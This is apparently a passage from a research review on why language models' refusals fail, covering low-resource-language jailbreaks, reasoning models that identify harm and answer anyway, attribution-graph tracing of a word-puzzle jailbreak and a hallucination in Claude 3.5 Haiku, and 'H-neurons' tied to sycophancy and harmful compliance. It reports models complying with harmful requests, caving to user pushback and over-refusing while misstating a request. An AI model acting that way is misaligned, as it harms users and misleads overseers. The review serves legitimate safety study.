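The clearest recognition failures come from requests in languages that are scarce in training data. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same sentence structure and translated both into 17 other languages. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. In Llama, translation alone had an average attack success rate of about 8 per cent in the best-resourced languages and over 70 per cent in the less-resourced ones, reaching 97 per cent in Zulu and 100 per cent in Yoruba.

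They trained a probe in each language to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. For most languages, including a middle group with Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, the AUROC was at least 0.85. In Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues model refusal as a threshold, so that the model refuses when

r · h > τ,

where r is the refusal direction, h is the activation and τ is the level needed to refuse. On this account, requests in the middle group carry a harm signal that is readable but does not push h far enough along r. In the lowest-resource languages, there is hardly any signal to push with.

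The harm signals in different languages also pointed in different directions. The smallest angle between a language's harmfulness subspace and English's was 40 to 65 degrees for high-resource languages and about 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource ones. If later layers respond only to the part of a signal that lies along the English one, a signal at angle θ contributes a fraction cos θ of its strength, which is 0.60 at 53 degrees and 0.05 at 87. The refusal mechanism would then be intact but not triggered, and Ifebi and colleagues found no case in which something suppressed refusal after an adequate harm signal had reached it. In the persona attack on Llama, by contrast, a harm signal was present and refusal was suppressed.

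The success rates may overstate how often the jailbreaks worked, because Ifebi and colleagues counted any coherent reply that was not a refusal as a success. Their test of coherence covered a reply's language, characters and length, but not whether it answered the question. A model that barely understands Yoruba may give an irrelevant reply and still count as jailbroken, so some of the 100 per cent success rate probably reflects ordinary capability errors.

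### Reasoning models that identify the harm and answer anyway

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives another way to distinguish the two failures. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models 2,000 harmful prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection and used Llama Guard to classify whether each final answer was harmful. They divided the written reasoning into three stages, in which the model notices a risk, analyses it and chooses how to respond. They used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check whether the first stage explicitly identified the risk.

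Across the models, nearly 80 per cent of the unsafe answers came after the model had identified the harm in its reasoning and then overridden that judgement. In DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7 per cent, so few of its unsafe answers came from failing to identify the harm. In 57 per cent of R1's overrides, the model attached a warning and answered anyway. In another 41 per cent, it reinterpreted the request as benign, for example by supposing that the user might be a student.

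The judging seems fairly reliable. Gemini 3 Pro checked all 2,000 samples and rated 90.4 per cent of the divisions into stages as accurate. Two human experts who checked 200 samples each rated more than 90 per cent as accurate. The labels for overridden harm correlated with the experts' labels at 0.83 and 0.85.

The definition of an override is more debatable. A model that first calls a request dangerous and then decides that it comes from a student has changed its judgement of the harm rather than simply ignoring it. If those cases counted as failures of recognition, R1's share of overrides would fall from 93.7 to about 55 per cent.

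The written reasoning also doesn't show that reasoning caused the unsafe answer. Mao and colleagues also ran three Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. The harmful answer rate fell from 41.4 to 35.4 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 35.6 to 32.3 in the 14-billion one and from 41.5 to 30.9 in the 32-billion one. The models therefore still gave between 74 and 91 per cent as many harmful answers. Reasoning raised the rate, but the models may have been disposed to answer many of these prompts anyway, and generated a justification while reasoning.

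Evidence from activations suggests something similar. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at each token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose to about the level of well-aligned models and stayed there through most of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly at the few template tokens that close it. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones, so its score may have reflected harmfulness during the reasoning and something closer to the decision at the end. Zhao and colleagues set out to remove this same confusion.

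Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that lowered the refusal score. Ablating about 3 per cent of heads brought the attack success rate below 10 per cent. This is better evidence than the probe because it suggests that the model could have refused and that particular components prevented it. Yin and colleagues also warn that ablating many heads can make the output collapse. A safety grader would not count gibberish as harmful, so the improvement would be more convincing with a measure of how useful the remaining answers were.

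Refusal may also be harder to separate from other abilities in reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) removed a refusal direction from four reasoning models and found that compliance with harmful requests rose in all of them. But it concludes that a single direction separates refusal from general capability less cleanly in these models than in ordinary chat models.

### Does the model use the signal?

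Most of this evidence depends on reading harmfulness from activations, but a model may not use the signal that a classifier reads, and that signal may not even represent harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from the last-layer activations of several models. The classifiers were at least 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from their training datasets but often failed on other datasets. One classifier, for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

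To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent and kept the phrasing, so that a request about making a weapon became one about making bread. The classifiers still labelled 63 to 92 per cent of these prompts malicious. When Wang and colleagues reworded the innocent prompts, accuracy returned to between 83 and 100 per cent. Simple word-counting classifiers with no access to the model did nearly as well on the original datasets. Innocent questions containing alarming words, such as one about killing a computer process, caused false alarms 40 to 80 per cent of the time.

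This is a serious problem for *HARC*'s directions, because the 300 harmful prompts came from one dataset and the 300 harmless ones from another. The difference in means will include any difference in phrasing between the two datasets. Matched prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it. The pairs in *Minionese* share a sentence structure but differ in exactly the words that make one prompt harmful, so a probe could still rely on vocabulary.

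Zhao and colleagues' clusters are open to the same doubt. If harmful requests that the model answered were phrased like those it refused, they would cluster together for that reason alone. Their reply experiment is much harder to dismiss, because adding a direction that represented only phrasing probably would not change the model's answer about whether baking a cake could cause harm, or cause refusals. So at least part of what they extracted can affect both the model's judgement of harm and whether it refuses.

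That shows what the signal can do when an experimenter amplifies it. It doesn't show that the model relies on the signal at its natural strength, or that the signal left over during a jailbreak is the one that produces a refusal when there is no attack. A more direct test would restore only the harmfulness signal during an attack that suppresses recognition and check whether the model refuses. If an attack leaves recognition intact, adding the harmfulness signal should have much less effect, and restoring the refusal signal should have more.

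### Which attacks resemble ordinary misunderstanding

The strongest case for treating some safety failures as capability errors is a model that complies with a harmful request in Zulu because it hardly understands the language. The same poor comprehension should make it do badly on harmless tasks in Zulu, though with less serious consequences, and more training in the language should reduce both kinds of error.

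Disguised requests are less straightforward because the model fails to register what the request is for, yet understands enough to carry it out. Misunderstanding fairly describes what happens before the reply begins, but a merely confused model could not go on to answer competently. Greater capability doesn't seem to help. Chua and colleagues graded the harmfulness of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the code disguise, the average rose from 0.35 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.69 in the 70-billion one, and from 0.42 to 0.63 between the 7-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen. If the problem were simply a lack of comprehension, the larger models should have recognised more of the disguised requests. Their ability to carry out these requests may instead have improved faster than their ability to recognise them, as happened with the encoded requests that GPT-4 could read and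 GPT-3.5 could not.

Some attacks get a model to comply even though it still recognises the harm, so the failure isn't a misunderstanding. When DeepSeek-R1 identifies a danger, adds a warning and answers anyway, teaching it more about the danger probably wouldn't change the outcome. The link between its judgement and its response needs to change. Some capability errors may be similar, because a model can hold the right answer internally and still state a wrong one. For hallucination, the corresponding question is whether the model registers that it lacks an answer before it makes one up.

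## A hallucination and a jailbreak traced in the same model

Sometimes a model instead registers that it has an answer when it doesn't. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that this was behind a hallucination by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They used the same method to trace how the model refused harmful requests and how a jailbreak partly succeeded, which makes the hallucination and the jailbreak easier to compare.

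### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph maps how features influence one another, and ultimately one output token, on a single prompt. To build one, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network with 30 million sparsely active features that replaces the model's feed-forward neurons. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder approximates the computation that turns some activations into others. For each prompt, they held the model's attention patterns fixed and added error terms for what the features failed to reproduce. They could then express the direct influence of one feature on another as a single number. They dropped connections that had little effect on the output and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

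The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested such hypotheses by changing features in the original model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output Sacramento.

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published successful cases, which can show that a mechanism exists but not how often it operates. The method also handled only prompts of up to about a hundred tokens, and many jailbreaks are longer. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend this kind of tracing.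 Their work is stronger evidence for the method than for the particular circuits in Haiku.

### Declining to answer is the default

Lindsey and colleagues invented a man called Michael Batkin and had the model complete a sentence, outside the chat format, about which sport he plays. It guessed pickleball. Guessing is reasonable for a system that has learned to continue text, since such a sentence usually ends with a sport. When a user asked the question in a chat, the model replied that it could find no record of him.

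The graph for that reply centres on a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or lacks information. Features that respond to all chats directly activate this group, so the model declines by default and can answer only if something switches the group off. A group of "unknown name" features activates it further, and these also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

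A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for Jordan, which activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, which were at most 10 per cent as active as they were on the Batkin question.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed each group of features in the original model. The table uses figures from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Strengths are multiples of the features' normal activation, and percentages are probabilities for the start of the reply.

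| Question about | Features changed | Strength | Declines | Names a sport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batkin | none | – | 99.7% | chess, 0.01% |
| Batkin | "known answer" | +5× | 9% | chess, 51% |
| Batkin | "unknown name" | −20× | 1% | chess, 88% |
| Jordan | none | – | about 0 | basketball, 99.9% |
| Jordan | "can't answer" | +20× | 54% | basketball, 34% |
| Jordan | "unknown name" | +20× | under 1% | basketball, 99% |

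Most of these results fit the circuit. Boosting the "known answer" features made the model hallucinate about Batkin, and boosting the "can't answer" features often made it decline a question about Jordan that it could easily answer. But boosting the "unknown name" features did not make it decline, even at strengths near the point where its output broke down. The strengths used were also far above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

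### A false paper with a famous name

The model also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study. With the "known answer" features boosted fivefold, it credited him with several papers but still did not name one. When they were boosted fifteenfold, it invented a work by him on ethical decisions in business.

When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, the model hallucinated without any intervention. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the features for declining. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. This was apparently a recognition failure, in which the model treated a familiar name as a sign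 that it had the answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that such errors can occur when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. This case is slightly different, because Lindsey and colleagues attribute the choice of paper to something the model had learned about Karpathy, that he works on deep learning.

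After naming the wrong paper, the model described other people as its main authors and then named a paper that Karpathy did co-write. So it may have had a correct answer but retrieved a wrong one first. The circuit explains why nothing stopped the model from answering, but not why the wrong paper came before the correct one. Suppressing the "known answer" features removed both papers from the reply.

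### Entity recognition before and after chat training

These features resemble ones that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found in open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each SAE feature by

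s = f(known) − f(unknown),

where f is the share of entities in a group on which the feature is active. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. The best features came from the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One feature for unknown entities also fired on the misspelt name "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base model, but the features also controlled whether the chat version declined to answer. They asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every time, and removing its direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The steering was again strong, about twice the size of the residual stream. Effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma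 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing test of familiarity to a new behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found that base models already distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, which suggests a similar history for safety refusals. The two kinds of refusal may have arisen in the same way at the same stage of training, but they could still use different components.

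Besides controlling refusals, the entity features affect attention. In Gemma, some later attention heads retrieve facts about an entity from the last token of its name, and they attend to that token less when the entity is unknown. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for well-known entities, while adding the "known" feature increased it. Changing these features to study refusal may therefore also change how well the model recalls facts. If accuracy and refusals shifted together, the common cause could be the model's familiarity with a name, which has little to do with harm.

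Some hallucinations may instead be response failures. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that the Gemma chat model had answered, rightly or wrongly, and found a feature associated with undisclosed or uncertain information. The feature's activity just before the reply distinguished correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model often answered despite some internal sign of doubt.

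### How a harmful request leads to a refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed, although it would advertise either one alone. In the graph, the combination activates features for the danger of mixing the two chemicals. These activate general "harmful request" features, which activate refusal features and then features for "I", the word Claude usually starts a refusal with.

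Lindsey and colleagues suppressed different parts of this chain. When they suppressed the danger features, the model wrote the advertisement. It eventually added a warning because they had not suppressed those features on the words of its own reply. When they suppressed the "harmful request" features instead, the model still represented the danger but didn't immediately refuse, and it wrote something closer to a public safety notice. These results come from a different method and a commercial model, and they support Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal.

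The "harmful request" features draw on many narrower ones, such as features for assassination and blackmail. The narrower features are active mostly on text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones are active mostly in chats where a user asks for something harmful. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text also contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model learned about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected them to a general category that triggers refusal. They did not track these connections as they formed, so this remains a hypothesis.

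Across 200 other harmful prompts, several dozen features regularly contributed to refusals. These features fell loosely into several groups, which is more consistent with the cones of refusal directions found in open models than with a single switch for refusal.

### How the jailbreak got past the refusal circuit

The jailbreak hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked how to make it. The model gave some information and then refused. When a user asked plainly, features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making the weapon, which then activated the "harmful request" features.

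In the puzzle version, the model wrote out the hidden word without first representing what it meant. Separate groups of features each promoted part of the spelling, and their effects combined only in the output. The model had about a 10 per cent chance of misspelling the end of the word, as one would expect if it was not working from the whole word. Until it had written the word, it had no representation of the weapon that could have triggered a refusal.

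This is a comprehension error. The model solved a word puzzle, a permitted task, without understanding the solution. Safety training could not have helped at that point unless the model had also learned to work out such puzzles before replying, or to treat them as suspicious.

Writing the word did not immediately fix the problem. It activated features for the weapon but not for making it. Lindsey and colleagues found two plausible harm or refusal features on that word, but these reached only about 30 and 10 per cent of their maximum activation on the plain request. This is probably because the model's attention heads had not linked the weapon to the request for instructions.

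An intervention supported this explanation. Just after the model wrote the word, Lindsey and colleagues activated a feature for making the weapon at ten times the level it naturally reached later. The "harmful request" features rose to about 70 per cent of their level on the plain request, and the probability of an immediate refusal rose from negligible to 85 per cent. Activating a feature for the weapon in general, even at fifty times its normal level, raised that probability to only 6 per cent. This comparison makes it less likely that any strong intervention would have produced a refusal. The experiment also shows that the refusal circuit still worked when it received the right input.

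The model then restated the request in its own words, and the features for making the weapon reached about 80 per cent of their level on the plain request. It now represented what the user was asking for, but the probability that it would begin a refusal was still only about 5 per cent, so the recognition failure had become a response failure. A slight change to the puzzle's wording made a refusal likely at the same point. One word later, about 30 per cent of continuations still avoided giving specific information. Once the model had begun to give it, grammar and consistency left almost no chance that it would stop before the end of the clause or sentence.

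The model refused in the next sentence. In the graph, "new sentence" features combined with the "harmful request" features to produce a word of contrast, such as "however", and then a refusal. Switching off the "new sentence" features made the model refuse more directly when attention patterns were held fixed, but continue complying when they were free to change. The features evidently affect refusal through attention, which the graphs don't explain. Attention also matters to why the model failed to connect the weapon with the request, so the account of that failure rests more on the intervention than on the graph.

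### A disguise that failed

The pressure to finish a sentence can also keep a refusal going. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary findings, two of the researchers traced the model's refusal of a prompt that disguised the same word more crudely. They had expected the refusal to depend on the features for making the weapon, but found no sign of those features in the graph.

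They then replaced the harmful request with a harmless question about how to detect such a weapon. The model still refused, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one. According to the graph, the model had begun a refusal, and completing the sentence required something harmful to refuse. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the sentence ended with an accurate description of the question instead.

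The reply contained both an over-refusal and a false statement about the user's request. The model made the false statement because it was completing the refusal, so its tendency to continue a reply consistently is not specific to harmful compliance. Anthropic describes the features behind this tendency as normally very helpful. Error terms hid the original cause of the refusal. The researchers suspected that the disguise resembled attacks from the model's training, but found no direct evidence.

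### Where the two circuits differ

The false Karpathy paper and the jailbreak both began with a mistaken assessment of the prompt, but the mistakes had opposite effects on the circuits:

| | False Karpathy paper | Jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features that would stop the answer | "can't answer" | "harmful request" |
| Their state before the model assesses the prompt | on | off |
| What went wrong | a familiar name switched them off | the weapon and the request did not combine to switch them on |
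| What restored refusal | suppressing "known answer" features | activating a feature for making the weapon |

The model hallucinated because it wrongly suppressed a refusal mechanism that was already active, whereas in the jailbreak it failed to activate refusal in the first place. The two failures therefore call for different repairs. Making the "known answer" features harder to activate should reduce false answers about famous people, but it would not obviously help the model understand a disguised request.

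In both failures, the mechanism for declining received a wrong input but otherwise seems to have worked. Even if Haiku detects harm and missing knowledge separately but uses a shared part to stop an answer, a fault in that part doesn't seem to have caused the false paper or the start of the jailbreak. Such a fault is more likely to explain the later stage of the jailbreak, because by then the model represented the harm and continued anyway.

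The two failures are also loosely similar in another way. Once the model had started to name a paper, it supplied a plausible one, and once it had started to give instructions, it finished the sentence. Both fit a system that has learned to continue text. But correct answers and refusals depend on the same tendency, so finding it in both failures is weak evidence of a special link between them. Hanna and colleagues faced the same difficulty when nearly every pair of language circuits overlapped.

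Lindsey and colleagues do not report testing whether the two circuits share features. The graphs for declining over Batkin and for refusing a harmful request both trace back from the word "I", so some overlap in the last features before the output would be unsurprising. Overlap in earlier features would be more informative. One reason to look for it is that the "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant questions a premise. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, Llama-3 8B became worse at questioning a premise after they removed its refusal direction, but nobody has shown that this direction and Haiku's features have the same function.

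Son and colleagues provide closer evidence from open models. Adding either their knowledge-refusal or their safety-refusal direction generally made models decline more of both kinds of answerable question. The effect was strong in a version of Llama that they had trained on both kinds of refusal, but small in the corresponding Gemma. They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on a common component. That isn't additional evidence of sharing, because for two directions of length one the projection onto the line midway between them is

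√((1 + cos θ) / 2),

which gives exactly this range for their cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. Ablating ten selected attention heads reduced the part specific to knowledge refusals much more than ablating random heads did, so at least some of the components seem to be separate.

The Batkin circuit also covers only one kind of capability error. It helps explain false answers about people and their work, but not ordinary arithmetic mistakes or the faked calculation that Lindsey and colleagues traced in the same study. They conjecture that more advanced models may assess what they know in more sophisticated ways, so later models may rely less on familiarity.

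A direct test in Haiku would be to suppress the "can't answer" features during a plainly harmful request, and the "harmful request" features during the question about Batkin. If each intervention weakened only its own kind of refusal, the result would be a double dissociation. If suppressing the "can't answer" features also made the model comply with harmful requests, the two circuits would share more than the published graphs show.

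## Neurons that predict hallucination and raise harmful compliance

Nobody has reported that test in Haiku, but Gao, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on six open models in *H-Neurons*. They found the feed-forward neurons that best predicted hallucination, then turned them up and down and measured how often the models gave in to false premises, misleading documents, user pushback and jailbreaks. Amplifying the neurons generally made the models give in more, and suppressing them had the opposite effect. If this holds up, a capability error and a safety failure share components, and one intervention raises or lowers both.

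### Finding the neurons

A feed-forward neuron j has an activation zⱼ and a fixed output vector wⱼ, and it adds zⱼwⱼ to its layer's output. Gao and colleagues measured its contribution at each token as

cⱼ = ‖zⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖h‖,

where h is the layer's whole feed-forward output. A very active neuron can still contribute little if its output vector is short. The measure captures how much a neuron writes to the residual stream but ignores the direction, so it can't show whether the neuron pushes the model towards answering.

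The researchers asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz set, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. GPT-4o marked the words that gave the answer, and the researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over those words and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer words of false responses from everything else, including the answer words of true ones. This made it less likely to select neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact.

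The regression estimates the probability of hallucination as σ(Σ θⱼcⱼ), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adds a penalty λ Σ |θⱼ|, which sets most of the weights θⱼ to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. They found only 0.01 to 0.35 H-neurons per thousand neurons, with about nine in Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers chose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the H-neurons suppressed. This favoured neurons that could be suppressed without lowering that score.

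### Detection, and a failure on invented entities

Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new TriviaQA questions, web questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes a medicine with a made-up name. The table gives detection accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy from the same number of random neurons in brackets.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
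| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

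On questions about real things, H-neurons were 7 to 20 points more accurate than random neurons at predicting hallucination. The gains were often larger on invented entities, but in Llama-3.1-8B the H-neurons did worse than random neurons on them. Gao and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their statement that H-neurons did better in every model and setting. The exception matters because an answer about something that doesn't exist is the clearest case of making things up, and the closest to the question about Michael Batkin. Calibration may partly explain it, since accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off, and the classifier might still rank false answers above true ones if the cut-off were in the wrong place.

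### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activation of every H-neuron by a factor α between 0 and 3. At 0 the neurons contribute nothing, at 1 the model is unchanged, and at 3 their output triples. They ran four tests:

| Test | What the model faces | What counts as compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FalseQA | a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers | answering without correcting the premise |
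| FaithEval | a passage of fabricated information and a question about it | choosing the answer that the passage supports |
| Sycophancy | a user who doubts the model's correct answer | switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | 390 harmful questions, each inside a jailbreak template | giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of α, compliance rose by about 9 and 7 points, respectively, between removing the neurons and tripling their activations. These slopes are averages over the four tests, so they don't show how much harmful compliance rose.

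Compliance did not always rise steadily with the scaling factor. Some models complied less at intermediate factors on FalseQA and Jailbreak, and Gemma-3-4B became more sycophantic at first and then less so. Gao and colleagues suggest this happens because strong amplification pushes the model's activations outside their normal range. That is plausible, but the same effect could also have caused some of the increases in compliance.

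They think the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user even when the response is false or unsafe. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user seems to expect one, and it helps with a harmful request for the same reason.

The method used to find the neurons gives little support to the over-compliance reading. The regression compared wrong answers with right ones, and its training set included no responses in which a model declined to answer. The selected neurons could track unfamiliar subjects or low confidence just as well as over-compliance, so the evidence for this reading comes almost entirely from the scaling experiment.

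### Why training rewards guessing

H-neurons seem to become linked with hallucination during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. When Gao and colleagues applied the same classifiers to the six base models, they detected hallucination well above chance, with an AUROC over 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. Instruction tuning also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. On a scale from 0 for the most altered neuron to 1 for the least, H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and more than 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. These results can't show when the link with harmful compliance formed, because a base model has not yet learned the refusals that the neurons would weaken.

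Gao and colleagues present this as evidence for a theory by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which explains why a model would make false statements even if its training text contained none. The theory compares writing true statements with the apparently easier task of labelling statements as valid or not. Any language model can do this labelling, by calling a statement valid if it assigns the statement a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

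err ≥ 2·errᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, errᵥ is its error rate at labelling, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which should be small after the initial training. For birthdays, each true date has 364 false rivals, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Nothing in the text lets a model work out a birthday that it hasn't seen, so errᵥ is large and the model must often be wrong. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

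Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, which is always better than nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that score answers this way, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. If a wrong answer cost c points, guessing would pay only when

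p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent confident. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of existing benchmarks, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others.

This theory explains hallucination without assuming that models tend to please the user. Rare facts are hard to learn and tests reward guessing, but neither explains why a model would help with a harmful request, which developers train it to refuse. The proof also holds for any model that approximates the distribution of its training text, whatever its architecture, so it doesn't predict that a few neurons would be responsible. The theory is compatible with the over-compliance hypothesis, but equally compatible with hallucination and harmful compliance having separate mechanisms.

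### Two attempts to reproduce the findings

Cavus and colleagues re-examined H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Detection held up. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, and MedGemma's scores were somewhat lower on all three. They also scaled the neurons and measured accuracy on 500 questions, with five random seeds:

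| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-neurons suppressed | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons, same layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

They conclude that the neurons have a real but small causal effect. On TriviaQA, suppressing them lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, so only about 1 point is specific to the H-neurons. The significance test compared suppression with the unchanged model, so it doesn't establish that the H-neurons' effect differs from that of random neurons.

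Accuracy fell both when Cavus and colleagues suppressed these neurons and when they doubled the neurons' activity. If the neurons cause hallucination, suppressing them might be expected to raise accuracy, so this pattern looks more like mild damage than control over hallucination. But they scored explicit refusals as wrong, and a model that complied less might decline questions it would otherwise have guessed correctly. Counting refusals separately would have shown whether the model became more cautious or made more errors.

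Their doubts about localisation are better supported. Of the 22 H-neurons selected across three question sets in Gemma, 19 correlated above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the regression had left out. Refitting on resampled data produced only moderately similar lists, with an average overlap (the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either) between 0.45 and 0.69. Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.45 would share about six neurons. When the regression used a different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the H-neurons ranked among its top choices. The lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three lists.

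The few neurons that Gao and colleagues identified are therefore probably a sample from a larger group with similar activity. This weakens the claim that hallucination depends on fewer than 0.1 per cent of neurons more than it weakens the link with compliance. Cavus and colleagues measured only accuracy on factual questions, so they did not retest that link. They also did not check whether the interventions harmed the models' general abilities, a check they call the most important follow-up.

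In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) report a less favourable result. They trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task used for training and 0.563 on the others. Their tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code, and they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer between sets of factual questions, where every probe beat chance on the other sets. Together, these results suggest that the signal generalises fairly well across factual recall but not to every kind of error.

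Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons in three models, by factors from 0 to 3. Removing them changed the error rate by only 0.19 percentage points and tripling them by 0.06, and neither change was significant. This is weak evidence against over-compliance, because a model choosing between fixed options has little opportunity to decline, so a stronger or weaker tendency to comply might not affect its score. Vaddi and Vaddi also used a simpler measure of contribution that doesn't divide by the layer's output, which may have selected different neurons.

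### A tendency to comply, a wider group of neurons, or damage

Other interventions give the over-compliance hypothesis some support. In Itai and colleagues' experiment, weakening a model's refusals of harmful requests also led it to invent an actress. *Steering Externalities* reports the reverse effect, in which steering models to comply with ordinary requests also suppressed their refusals of harmful ones.

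But the four behaviours don't always change together. When Itai and colleagues steered along a direction for ambiguous questions, the model's rate of declining changed for questions about fictional entities but not for harmful requests. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, searched separately for the neurons behind refusal and sycophancy. Removing 20 neurons from a small Qwen model reduced how often it gave in to user pushback from 36.7 per cent to zero on 30 questions, but made it worse at correcting false claims when they first came up. If a single tendency to comply caused both failures, removing those neurons should have reduced both. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports different internal patterns for failed refusals and sycophancy in Gemma 2 models. Failed refusals involved a shift towards producing step-by-step actions, while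 sycophancy involved a general weakening of independent judgement. These descriptions depend on how the researchers labelled the models' features, so they are weaker evidence than the interventions. Steering a model towards truthfulness can also weaken its refusals, whereas the over-compliance explanation predicts that it would strengthen them.

The correlated neurons may together carry a broader signal, such as uncertainty or the pressure to continue with a plausible answer, that affects several behaviours. This would explain why Cavus and colleagues found so many substitutes and why the classifiers work on new sets of questions. A shared mechanism would still be possible, but it would be spread over many neurons, and "compliance" might be the wrong name for it.

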